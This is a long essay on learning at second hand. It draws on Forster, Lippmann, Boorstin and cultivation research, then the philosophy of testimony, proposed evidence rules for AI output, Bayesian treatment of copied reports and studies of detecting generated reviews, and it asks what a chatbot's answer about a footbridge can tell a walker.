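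Early in the story, a lecturer on the sea has put on a respirator and gone to look at it. Later the authorities abolish respirators, and lecturers find a talk on the sea just as stimulating when they compile it from earlier talks. "Beware of first-hand ideas!" warns one lecturer, who wants his audience to learn about the French Revolution from what he thinks one scholar thought another scholar thought, and so on back to Mirabeau, who took part in it. He says his listeners' descendants will be even luckier because the chain will be longer.

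He has an argument for this, which is that the people in the chain correct each other's biases. They could do so if each had looked at the evidence separately, just as three walkers who report independently on a footbridge are more reliable together than one. But in his chain, each person has heard only the one before. Suppose the subject is a yes-or-no fact, the first speaker has it right, and everyone who passes it on reverses it one time in ten. After n people, the chance that it is still right is

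(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

For ten people, that is about 55%, barely better than tossing a coin.

The story also shows how people might fail to notice gaps in second-hand knowledge. Kuno climbs to the surface and sees a woman living there. Vashti is sure that nobody can live there, and asks whether any airship has detected such people or any lecturer has dealt with them. None has, but the lecturers no longer go outside, so they would be unlikely to know.

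In "The Machine Stops" (1909), Forster accurately predicted the video call but was wrong about how people would use it. In the story, airships fly empty because everywhere has become alike and nobody wants to travel. People with televisions and telephones travel far more than people did in 1909, often to places they first saw on a screen, and oceanographers still go to sea. The disaster in the story depends on society giving up collecting observations, and neither print nor television led to that.

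### Pictures of the world, and events made for pictures

The journalist Walter Lippmann worried about people who want to see events for themselves but can't. *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads* (Lippmann, 1922) begins with a remote island where English, French and German people lived in 1914. A mail steamer came every sixty days. In mid-September it brought news that their countries had been at war for over six weeks, during which the islanders had gone on behaving as friends.

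Lippmann called the picture that stands between people and the world a *pseudo-environment*. People respond to the picture, but their actions have consequences in the real world. In his example, Miss Sherwin, who lives in a small American town, can't imagine three million soldiers in France, so she thinks of the war as a duel between the French general Joffre and the Kaiser. Joffre's staff helped to maintain such pictures. When a photographer visited his office, somebody noticed that the walls had no maps. The public expected a general to have maps, so the staff put some up and took them down afterwards.

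Lippmann thought everyone needs such pictures because the world is too large to know directly. He even counted scientists' models among them. It matters how accurate the pictures are and whether people discover the errors in them. He thought people discover errors quickly if they act on things or on other people. A walker who wrongly believes there is a footbridge over a stream will find out on reaching it. But someone who only thinks or feels something about a distant war can stay wrong for years.

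In Lippmann's examples, though, the correction mostly comes from other people's reports. The islanders could not learn about the war from their experience of each other, and heard of it from the ship's captain. Lippmann also describes a girl in Pennsylvania who saw a cracked windowpane and took it as a sign that her father had died. She mourned for hours, until a telegram showed that he was alive.

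Forty years later, the historian Daniel Boorstin complained that people preferred pictures even when they could see the real thing. In a radio interview, Terkel's *Daniel Boorstin discusses his book "The Image"*, he traced the idea to a car brochure that showed a family at the Grand Canyon. The wife and children were in the front seat, and the husband stood with his back to the canyon to photograph them.

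Boorstin used the term *pseudo-event* for an event that someone plans mainly so that others will report it. His definition, which *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances* reprints, uses the example of a hotel that wants more prestige. The hotel celebrates its thirtieth anniversary instead of hiring a better chef or improving the plumbing. The celebration makes it look like a distinguished institution, which helps it become one.

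Going to see for oneself gives little protection against this. A guest at the anniversary dinner has first-hand experience of a dinner, and a newspaper report of it may be accurate. But neither the guest nor the reporter has learned anything about the plumbing, which they could test by running a bath upstairs.

Boorstin's history is less convincing than his examples. Whitfield (2017), in *The Image Revisited*, admires the book but notes that Boorstin complains about modern hoaxes and overlooks much older ones, such as the Donation of Constantine, a medieval forgery. Boorstin also qualified his own case, telling Terkel that pseudo-events can be useful and that advertisers have more freedom with cigarettes and beer, whose brands are hard to tell apart, than with cars. If a car won't start in cold weather, he said, "that's a fact". This is close to Lippmann's point about action, since owners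 learn whether the car starts by trying to start it.

In 1956, the philosopher Günther Anders argued that a broadcast leaves viewers neither present at an event nor simply absent from it, and that organisers then begin to shape events to suit the broadcast. Neil Postman, in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), argued that television was turning news and politics into entertainment. He also complained that since the telegraph, most news has been about things its audience can't do anything about. If he was right, people rarely act on the news and so rarely discover what they have got wrong about it.

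The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard went furthest, claiming that images had stopped copying anything and had become a reality of their own. Whitfield treats Baudrillard's "hyper-reality" as a foreigner's attempt to describe the America that Boorstin had already described. Baudrillard's claim is hard to believe as a general account of the news, since wars and floods kill people whatever the images show. It better fits a model-written report of a walk that nobody took.

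Christine Rosen's *The Extinction of Experience* (2024) extends the complaint to smartphones and other digital technology. Rosen argues that people are losing activities such as talking face to face, writing by hand and waiting without a screen. These may well be losses, but typing a letter is as much a first-hand experience as writing one with a pen, so a decline in handwritten letters doesn't show that people are learning about the world at second hand.

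### The parade on the street and on the screen

Sociologists began to test such fears soon after television arrived. In 1951, Chicago held a parade for General Douglas MacArthur, whom President Truman had just dismissed from command in the Korean War. Kurt and Gladys Lang compared what people saw from the kerb with what viewers saw at home. Observers in the street described a long wait and a brief glimpse of the general. Television cameras followed him past one cheering crowd after another, which made the day look far more exciting.

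In a later book, Lang and Lang added studies of party conventions and of the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debates. They concluded that attending an event differs from watching it on television, and that networks could give markedly different impressions of the same event. Television viewers could learn more about what MacArthur did that day than a spectator standing on one corner, but they could easily have overestimated Chicago's excitement if they judged it from the same pictures.

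### What heavy viewers believe

The largest body of evidence comes from George Gerbner, an American communication researcher. Gerbner and his colleagues described television as "a centralized system of storytelling", in which dramas, commercials and news present much the same picture of the world. Their *cultivation hypothesis* is that the more television people watch, the more they come to believe the real world resembles what they see on it.

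To test this, the researchers first needed to know what television showed. They had been analysing sample weeks of programmes since 1967, according to Aberystwyth University. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* puts crime in prime-time programmes at at least ten times its real rate. The researchers then surveyed the public about the real world, without mentioning television, and noted which answers were closer to what television showed.

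Finally, they compared light and heavy viewers who were otherwise similar, for example in age or education. Gerbner called the difference in how often the two groups gave the television answer the *cultivation differential*. If 50% of heavy viewers and 40% of light viewers gave that answer, the differential would be 10 percentage points. In a typical result reported by A First Look, a website that accompanies a communication textbook, heavy viewers thought that 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought that 1% did. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives.

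In 1980, the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national survey data that Gerbner's team had used. He found that people who watched no television were often more fearful and gloomy than light viewers, and that those who watched eight or more hours a day were often less so than ordinary heavy viewers. If television caused fear, both results should be reversed. When Hirsch controlled for several characteristics at once, such as age, sex, race and education, the link between viewing and beliefs almost disappeared.

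Gerbner and his colleagues replied that television affects different groups differently. They said it draws people with varied opinions towards a common view, which they called *mainstreaming*, and affects people more when their own lives resemble what they see on screen, which they called *resonance*. Both ideas are plausible, but a theory that allows the effect to be strong in one group, absent in another and reversed in a third is very hard to refute.

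Other critics suggested that fear leads people to watch television, rather than the reverse, because frightened people stay at home. McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* reports that the theorists respond by asking where the fear came from. This is a weak answer, since the fear may have come from living on a dangerous street.

Researchers have since combined the results of many such studies. Morgan and Shanahan did so in 1997 and found an average correlation of 0.09 between viewing and beliefs. In 2021, the same two researchers and Erik Hermann combined 3,842 results from 406 separate samples and found 0.107. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in people's answers that goes along with variation in how much they watch:

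0.09² ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

0.107² ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

About 99% of the variation in people's beliefs is therefore statistically unrelated to how much television they watch. If half of a population were heavy viewers and half of the whole population gave the television answer, a correlation of 0.107 would mean that about 55% of heavy viewers gave it, compared with about 45% of light viewers. Michael Morgan had worked with Gerbner for years, so these small figures did not come from hostile reviewers.

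The effect has been stable over five decades, despite large changes in what people watch and how. Some studies of crime suggested that particular programmes matter more than total viewing. For instance, a survey of Florida adults by Chiricos, Eschholz and Gertz (1997) linked fear of crime to watching television news and listening to radio news. But across all topics, the 2021 analysis found a stronger effect for total viewing than for particular programmes, although the difference has shrunk over time.

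Gerbner's defenders can fairly argue that these comparisons miss any effect that light and heavy viewers share, since even people who never watch television talk to people who do. Comparing viewers within one country can't settle this. But if television had largely replaced experience as a source of beliefs, people who watched five hours a day would probably differ from people who watched one hour more than they do.

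### When experience limits what the media can do

One likely reason for the small effect is that people have other ways to learn about much of what they see on television. In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* (1978), Harold Zucker compared the amount of network news about six issues with the share of Americans who told pollsters that each was the country's most important problem. He classed the cost of living, unemployment and crime as issues people run into in daily life whether or not they follow the news, and pollution, drug abuse and the energy crisis as issues they know about mainly from the media.

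Public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy tended to rise after news coverage did, but coverage had little such influence on concern about the other three issues. Shoppers can see that meat prices have risen without hearing it on the news. However, six issues is a small sample, and it is debatable whether most people experience crime as directly as they experience prices.

Resonance, by contrast, is the idea that experience makes television more persuasive. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald tested the link between television and fear of crime in Toronto in 1979, surveying high-crime and low-crime areas in both the city and the suburbs. Across the whole sample, people who watched more television were more afraid. Most of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much crime each area had, which suggests that heavy viewers were afraid partly because more of them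 lived in dangerous places. But the link remained in the high-crime part of the city. Gerbner's team took this as support for resonance, since what people there saw on television matched what they experienced in their neighborhood.

These findings are compatible. A report should have less influence on people whose experience contradicts it and more on people whose experience confirms it. The experience also has to be relevant to the question. Someone who has lived on a quiet street for twenty years has good evidence that the street is safe, but almost none about what proportion of the country works in law enforcement. Nobody can observe that proportion directly, so it is hardly surprising if people base their estimates on the police officers they see on television.

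### Someone who was there

Print and television had relatively little power to replace first-hand experience, partly because they still depended on it. Broadcasters had to put a camera on the parade route, and Boyle had to run his air pump. Readers who doubted his account could write to him, or to Wallis or Wren, who had witnessed one of his experiments.

A named author can be wrong or dishonest, but doubters have somebody to question. Alex Haley's *Roots* (1976) traced his family back to an African called Kunta Kinte and sold over six million copies in hardcover. Historians and journalists then checked the genealogy. Whitfield notes that the man Haley had identified as his ancestor landed in Annapolis four years too late to be the right person. Haley responded by calling the book "faction", a mixture of fact and fiction. Critics could find the error because he had named people, places and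 dates and said how he knew.

Video has become weaker evidence of what happened. Footage of a parade used to mean that somebody had taken a camera to one. But Whitfield mentions that in 2017 researchers at the University of Washington announced that they could make a video of Barack Obama delivering lines he had never spoken on camera.

Generated text may have a link of this kind, as when a system finds the warden's notice and cites it. When a model writes from its weights alone, there may be no particular person to ask, and philosophers disagree about whether such text can pass on knowledge at all. Such text can still have every feature that made Boyle believable, since a model can easily add a patch of ice on the third stepping stone, a boot that leaked, and a modest "perhaps".

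Generated text also overcomes Socrates' complaint that written words give the same answer every time, because a chatbot will respond to as many questions as the reader likes. But Socrates wanted the answers to come from someone who knew. In the *Phaedrus*, before the story of Theuth, he discusses Tisias, a teacher of rhetoric who told speakers in court to prefer what was likely to what had happened. If a weak but brave man had beaten up a strong coward, Tisias advised both of them to lie, because no jury would believe the truth. The walker has a similar problem with a footbridge that stood for forty years and fell down last Tuesday. A model without access to that news will probably describe the bridge as open, and questioning it won't put the walker in touch with anyone who has been to look.

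## Can a text that no witness wrote pass on knowledge?

A walker who phones a hut warden and learns that the footbridge is down has only the warden's word for it. Rebus Community's textbook *Social Epistemology* treats this as a puzzle, because the listener relies on the speaker without receiving the speaker's evidence. Few philosophers conclude that the listener learns nothing. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from other people's reports.

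Philosophers disagree about what makes the walker's trust reasonable. Some think the speaker must know what she is talking about, while others think the source only has to be usually right. Generated text has a much better chance of meeting the second requirement.

### Does trust have to be earned?

Hume thought our trust in reports rests on our experience of how often they turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the modern version of his view. A listener may believe a report only if she has reasons, not drawn from other people's reports, to think it reliable, and no good reason to think it false. Philosophers call this *reductionism* because it explains trust in terms of perception, memory and inference. Our walker, who has rung the warden six times and found the path as described each time, infers that the warden is probably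 right again.

That works for a warden the walker knows, but less well for reports in general. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could check whether people usually tell the truth. The walker might check the warden's word against the postman's, but then she needs a reason to trust the postman. People also don't have time to confirm more than a small part of what they have heard about history or medicine. Elizabeth Fricker added that it isn't sensible to measure the reliability of reports in general, since people are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics.

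A reductionist can make a weaker demand and ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. But three-year-olds learn from their parents without checking whether they are reliable, and a traveller in a new country can learn the way to her hotel from a stranger she knows almost nothing about. Some reductionists reply that the setting gives the traveller reasons for trust. This seems partly right, since strangers gain little by sending tourists the wrong way.

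Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust needs no such proof. He held that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. A listener may therefore believe a report unless she has a reason to doubt it, much as she may believe what she sees. Coady defended a similar view. Critics usually object that it licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, imagined someone who watches aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which records that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the notebook or to believe it, so believing it would be rash.

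Reid's argument doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on human dispositions. A model's dispositions come from training that rewarded likely words and answers that raters approved of. Hume's argument can apply to anything with a track record, including a river gauge. But its standard is hard to meet here, because a model's record on capital cities is little evidence of its record on footbridges, and the walker has probably never checked its answers about footbridges.

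Some philosophers combine the two approaches. One such view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up as "it takes two to tango", is that the listener needs only modest reasons for trust, but the speaker must be reliable. This fits the case of the stranger in the street fairly well. It also fits generated text, because it separates whether the reader's trust is sensible from whether the source is reliable, and confident writing can blur the two. A sensible reader can still fail to gain knowledge if the text was a guess.

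### Passing on what one doesn't believe

According to a well-known principle, testimony can transmit knowledge but never create it. If a listener comes to know something by taking a speaker's word for it, the speaker must have known it first. Suppose a man guesses that a bridge is down, tells a walker, and happens to be right. If she believes him, her belief is true only by luck, and she can't get knowledge from him that he didn't have. If the principle is right and a language model knows nothing, then nobody can gain knowledge by taking a model's word.

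Lackey's best-known counterexample is a schoolteacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because she thinks her job requires it. Knowledge requires belief, so the teacher doesn't know that humans descend from earlier species. Her pupils, though, seem to know it after the lesson, because they believe it and learned it from a reliable teacher.

A defender of the principle can reply that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists, and that the teacher relays it. Similarly, the warden might dictate a notice about the footbridge to her nephew, who types it up even though he is sure she has the wrong bridge. People who read the notice can still know that the bridge is down, because the warden knew. But this reply supports only a weaker principle, that somebody further back must have known, though not necessarily the last speaker. A language model can satisfy this weaker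 principle by repeating something that a knowledgeable person wrote.

Even the weaker principle looks too strict. Suppose a ranger reports that Thursday's flood carried away every wooden bridge below the lake. The ranger counted wreckage and doesn't know the bridges by name. An old guidebook describes the footbridge below the hut as wooden and places it below the lake. A system given both texts could write that the footbridge is down, which nobody had known. A person who combined the two reports would know this and could tell the walker. If the system combines reports just as dependably, the walker seems no worse off merely because it has no beliefs. She does need some reason to think the system dependable, and she can't get one from the sentence itself.

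*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* sets a higher standard for knowledge. It separates *reliabilist* justification, which a belief has if it comes from a dependable source, from *reflective* justification, which a person has when they understand the grounds for a belief. It argues that models offer only the reliabilist kind, and that people who settle for correct answers will gradually stop understanding things. This is a reasonable worry about a student or a doctor. Applied strictly to the walker, though, the standard would also rule out the phone call, since she understands the warden's grounds no better than the model's. The paper allows for this case by letting people who can't evaluate a claim evaluate its source instead.

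### Must somebody have looked?

A chain of reports about the bridge often starts with somebody who stood at the stream, but it can also start with a hydrologist who calculates that the flood must have taken the bridge, or a camera on the bank that records the gap. Like an eyewitness's report, these depend on what happened to the bridge. If it had still been standing, the calculation would probably have come out differently and the camera would have shown planks.

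Šekrst (2026) calls this the Causation Condition in *Who Put the I in AI?* and takes it from older work on testimony and information. A speaker gives evidence about the weather only if the weather is one of the reasons she spoke. The paper is about whether models' statements about their own minds are evidence of anything, but the condition applies equally to statements about a bridge. The man in the pub fails it because he would have made the same guess if the bridge had been intact.

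American courts apply a stricter standard. Under *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify about a matter only if there is evidence that she has personal knowledge of it. According to the drafters' note, a witness testifying about something the senses can perceive must have had a chance to observe it and must have actually observed it. So the walker who stood at the stream can testify that the bridge was down, but her sister, who heard about it at dinner, can't. The rule makes an exception for experts, so the hydrologist could still give an opinion.

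If the sister repeated the walker's words in court to prove that the bridge was down, that would be hearsay. *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article* defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, and when a report passes through several people, each out-of-court statement needs its own exception.

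These are rules for running a fair trial, not a theory of knowledge, so they give no reason to disbelieve the sister when planning a walk. But courts have thought harder than most institutions about what can go wrong between an event and a report of it, and they are now deciding how to treat reports that no person made.

### A chatbot in the witness box

Rule 801 defines a statement as something that "a person" asserts, so a chatbot's sentence isn't hearsay. As a result, no rule squarely prevents a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it, according to the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University (reprinted in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). If the officer had asked a colleague instead, the hearsay rule would normally keep the colleague's conclusion out.

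The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers, proposed Rule 707 to close part of this gap. It was worried about cases in which a witness merely "pressed the button" on a program such as facial recognition and has no idea how it works. A human expert who reached the same conclusion would have to show that her methods were reliable, and the committee didn't want anyone to avoid that test by presenting a program's output instead.

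The committee's original draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters found too broad. Its revised draft, from May 2026, covers the products of artificial intelligence. A party offering such evidence without an expert would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. Showing this would ordinarily still require an expert, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance.

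Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee decided not to seek another round of public comment yet. The body above it also declined to act in June and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026, where it would consider whether the rule is needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

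Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Some would still be admissible under the hearsay rule's many exceptions, which he thinks would sort good machine evidence from bad surprisingly well. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had doubted that the rule applies, because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That reason is slightly odd, since courts distrust hearsay because the person who made the statement isn't there to be questioned, and a machine can't be questioned either.

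If a lawyer asked a chatbot to explain an earlier answer, it would compose new text that might not describe how the system had arrived at that answer. In its notes on the draft, the committee suggests more useful things to examine, such as what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have tested the system.

The two proposals would probably treat the footbridge differently. Suppose a hiker sues the park after falling into the stream, and the park's lawyer offers as evidence a chatbot's statement that the bridge was down. The statement's truth doesn't matter if he offers it only to show that the hiker had read a warning. But if he offers it to prove that the bridge was down, Bellin's rule would treat it like a remark by an absent neighbour. The revised Rule 707 might not apply, because it covers only output that would count as expert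 opinion if a person gave it, and noticing that a bridge is down takes no expertise.

### Writing in the sand

A chatbot's sentence has no author in the ordinary sense, so a useful comparison is a text with no author at all. The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a poem washed up by waves. A wave could likewise leave marks in the sand that read "The footbridge below the hut is down," and the footbridge could, by coincidence, be down.

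Perhaps these are only marks that look like words, because nobody meant anything by them. That would be a good reason not to call them testimony, but it wouldn't explain why the walker can't learn about the bridge from them. She can learn from plenty of things that nobody meant. If the flood leaves a pile of planks and a handrail on the bank below the hut, she can work out what has happened.

The marks are useless as evidence because the waves were just as likely to leave them if the bridge was standing. Having an author isn't enough to fix this. The man in the pub means every word he says, but he is still guessing.

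A language model differs greatly from waves that happen to leave marks resembling writing in the sand, because its training text links many of its claims to people who knew what they were writing about. But its claim about the condition of a bridge on a particular day may still depend on the bridge no more than the marks in the sand would.

### Four views of the same answer

Suppose a walker asks a chatbot about her route and reads, "The footbridge below the hut is down, so you will need to ford the stream." The chatbot may have written this after finding a notice the warden posted this morning. Or it may have done no search and relied on its training, which included a few old posts about a closure two years ago. The sentence could be the same either way, and this time it happens to be true. Philosophers have at least four views of what such an answer is, and each has difficulty accounting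 for one of these two cases.

People act as if chatbots testify. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an *informant*, whom people question and hold to account, and a *mere source*, such as a thermometer, which nobody argues with or suspects of insincerity. People treat chatbots as informants when they tell them they are wrong, accept their corrections, and get annoyed at evasive answers. Developers encourage this by building systems that apologise. This claim is about ordinary conversation, not every user, and Petruzella mostly leaves open what the outputs really are.

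That matters in the footbridge example, where the walker types, "Are you sure? I heard they'd fixed it." If the warden then changed her mind, the walker would learn something, because the warden would presumably have remembered a repair or gone to look. A chatbot working from its weights may also apologise and write that the bridge is open, but its only new information was the walker's doubt, so she learns nothing about the bridge from the correction. If the chatbot searched again, it might find a newer notice, and then she could learn something from its correction.

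Testimony also lets a listener pass challenges back to the speaker, which the philosopher Benjamin McMyler understands as a division of responsibility. If a friend asks the walker how she knows about the bridge, she can say, "Ask the warden." She can still say that if the system found the notice, but otherwise she has nobody to refer her friend to. If a company accepted legal responsibility for what its chatbot writes, the walker could complain to the company, but she still couldn't refer her friend to someone who had been to the stream.

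One view treats generated text as an instrument reading. The walker should judge the answer as she judges the river gauge, by how often it is right, and nobody needs to settle whether the system believes anything. The draft of Rule 707 is close to this view, since its notes would let a party who shows that a system has a low error rate overcome the fact that nobody can explain it.

The right error rate is hard to find. A gauge measures one thing in one place, but a chatbot answers all kinds of questions, so its average score has the same fault that Fricker found in averaging over all human reports. A fair test would use forty footbridges whose condition the park staff know, with perhaps half of them down, including some whose condition changed in the past week. A system that finds current notices might do very well. A system with no search might do well on bridges that haven't changed for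 years but badly on the ones a walker would need to ask about.

A model's answer may be an indirect report of what many authors have said, much as a newspaper can report that locals think a bridge is unsafe without naming any of them. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* comes close to this view when it describes models as passing on information that people have already established. That description fits the warden's notice, because the notice has one author, the walker can find her, and the system carried her message, as print once carried descriptions of experiments to people who hadn't watched them.

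It fits the answer from the model's weights much less well. Several people wrote about the valley, but training blends what they wrote with what others wrote about other valleys, so the answer may contain a claim that none of them made. One hiker wrote that the footbridge below the hut was old, and another, referring to a different bridge, wrote that a footbridge was down. Both were right, but a system that combined their posts could still produce the false sentence that the footbridge below the hut was down.

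Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that a model's output is produced without regard for truth. This differs from lying, because a liar cares about the truth, if only to steer people away from it. Their description seems to fit the answer from the weights. With slightly different old posts, the same process would have produced "open" just as smoothly, whatever the condition of the stream.

But a source can be indifferent and still pass on knowledge. A newsreader with no interest in footbridges can read the warden's notice aloud on local radio, and his listeners will know that the bridge is down. His indifference does no harm because he sticks to a script that someone else wrote with care. Lackey's example of the teacher supports a similar point about belief. So if a system dependably copies current notices, its lack of concern for truth doesn't stop the walker from learning from it, though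 it does give her a reason to check that there was a notice.

None of these views fits every generated answer. For the walker, the source of the claim about the bridge matters more. She can know that the bridge is down if the claim came from the notice and she can open the link and see today's date. If it came from the model's weights, her belief is true only by luck.

### "I loved the view"

Suppose the answer goes on, "The ridge above is exposed, but I loved the view." Most readers would believe the claim about the ridge but not the one about loving the view. Petruzella thinks they should explain why. They treat a model's factual claims as testimony, subject to checking, but dismiss its claims about inner states without examining them. He suspects they make this distinction because it suits them, since a model that really enjoyed or suffered things might have a claim on their consideration.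 He notes that researchers take a model's reports of its own uncertainty seriously because they are useful, but treat its reports of experience as noise.

He wants the same procedures for both kinds of claim. He accepts that the two kinds really do differ, but thinks the difference is less decisive than it looks. He isn't arguing that models have feelings, or that people should believe models when they claim to have them.

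A reader can meet this demand by asking the same questions about both parts of the answer and reaching different verdicts because their histories differ. Šekrst adds to the Causation Condition a Reference Condition, that a statement offered as evidence about a machine must actually be about that machine. The claim that the ridge is exposed may well pass the causal test, because hikers who found it exposed wrote posts that shaped the answer. "I loved the view" has a similar history. It comes from people who loved views, so it is weak evidence that hikers enjoy this one. It isn't evidence about the machine, because the "I" came from those people.

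Šekrst traced some of these histories in detail, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training text and copies of the models saved at many stages of training. The study covered 66 of these copies from the first phase of training, when a model learns to continue text, and three later versions of OLMo 2. It compared about 90,000 pieces of text that the models produced with their training text. The standard denial, in which a chatbot writes that as an AI it has no feelings, was almost absent from the text used in the first phase. It was common in the example dialogues that developers had picked to turn the model into an assistant. Those dialogues held around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in the first phase.

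After training on the dialogues, the model normally wrote about itself as an AI. Developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, which suppressed most of its remaining claims to be conscious. Yet the results still depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked the finished assistant for its diary, it described a typical human day. Removing the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation made more difference than any rewording of the question, and the model largely went back to behaving as it had before it became an assistant. A report of an inner state shouldn't change because of the formatting around it, so Šekrst concludes that none of these statements is good evidence about what goes on inside the models.

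The models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The best current systems are far larger and go through much more of the later kind of training, and Šekrst allows that they might behave differently. If training produced the denials, a model's statement that it has no feelings is no better as evidence than a statement that it has some. Petruzella makes the same point about training, and here his charge of inconsistency is correct, since people who laugh at "I loved the view" do sometimes quote "I'm only a program and don't feel anything" as though the program had examined itself and found no feelings.

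### Three walkers, or one walker three times

The walker doesn't always need a perfect source about the bridge, because several imperfect ones may agree. How strong their agreement is as evidence depends on where they got their information.

Say that before she has heard anything, she puts the odds that the bridge is down at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Walkers coming back from the valley are honest but not infallible, since some turn back in mist and some mistake one bridge for another. They report the bridge down 80% of the time when it is down, and 20% of the time when it is up. Bayes' rule for updating odds is

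new odds = old odds × P(report if down) / P(report if up)

The fraction here is 0.8 / 0.2, so each honest report that the bridge is down multiplies the odds by 4. One report takes them from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, or 50%. Three walkers who went separately and didn't talk to each other take them to

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

That is 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Now suppose that only one walker went. She posted a report, and a language model turned it into three articles for three websites. The first article is worth as much as her report, if the model copied it faithfully. The other two would have repeated her claim whether she was right or wrong, so each multiplies the odds by 1:

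1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1

The odds are 1 to 1, or 50%, exactly as if the reader had seen the original post and nothing else.

| What lies behind three texts that agree | Odds that the bridge is down | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate walkers | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two separate walkers, one of them copied | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One walker, copied three times | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Nobody who had any information about the bridge | 1 to 4 | 20% |

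A reader who mistakes three copies for three witnesses will be 94% sure of something she should consider only 50% likely. She may cancel a good walk or carry heavy wading boots up a hill unnecessarily, whereas at 50% she would probably ring the warden to check.

Reports that share a source can look independent, and this was a problem long before language models. If three friends all heard about the bridge from the same man in the pub, their accounts count as one report, and he was only guessing. Newspapers that print the same agency story also look like several sources, but they tend to use the same words, so an attentive reader can tell that the story has one source. A language model can word each copy differently and add invented details, which makes the articles look independent when they aren't.

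Often the reader doesn't know whether the three articles come from three walkers or from one. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely. If the bridge is down, the chance that all three articles report it down is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.8, or 0.656. If it is up, the chance is half of 0.2³ plus half of 0.2, or 0.104. The first chance is about 6.3 times the second, so the odds that the bridge is down rise from 1:4 to about 1.6:1, a probability of about 61%.

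That is much nearer to 50% than to 94%, even though she gave the three walkers an even chance of being real. Copies always agree, while separate walkers sometimes don't, so the agreement that impressed her is also a sign of copying. A fourth article would hardly help. She would learn far more by finding out how many people had been to the stream.

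## Can readers tell whether anyone's experience lies behind a text?

A walker who finds three trip reports about the footbridge needs to know how many of the writers had been to the stream, and often she has only their writing to go on. Researchers have mostly tested a slightly different question, whether people can distinguish a person's writing from a program's. A hiker who has a chatbot tidy his notes has still been to the stream. A hotel may also pay a man to praise rooms he has never slept in, and a reader who could spot every generated sentence would still believe him.

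### Profiles, restaurants and saucepans

The best-known experiments are now several years old. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) trained language models to write profiles like those people post when looking for work, a date or a paying guest. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read 7,600 profiles, some generated and some from real websites. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Paying them for correct answers didn't help much, and neither did feedback after each answer.

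Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, found the same with restaurant reviews. He had OpenAI's GPT-4 write reviews of places that real customers had reviewed in 2019, and asked it to include typos. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, 301 people took part in his two experiments, and those in the first correctly identified whether a review was human or generated about half the time. They mistook generated reviews for human ones more often than the reverse.

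Newer studies mostly agree. In *Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow, 2025), 151 consumers made 906 judgements of reviews and were right 53.2% of the time. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 British adults judged 50 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, half of them generated, and were right 50.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 67, apparently out of 100, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

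A breakdown of those answers shows how little a reader's impression was worth. Participants judged 65.8% of the real reviews to be real, and 64.2% of the generated ones. By the rule for updating odds, a reader who thinks a review looks real should therefore multiply the odds that it is real by

0.658 / 0.642 ≈ 1.02

A reader who began at even odds ends at 50.6%, so she has learned almost nothing from reading the review. Meng and colleagues also gave the reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, including the one that had written the fakes. The models did no better than the people.

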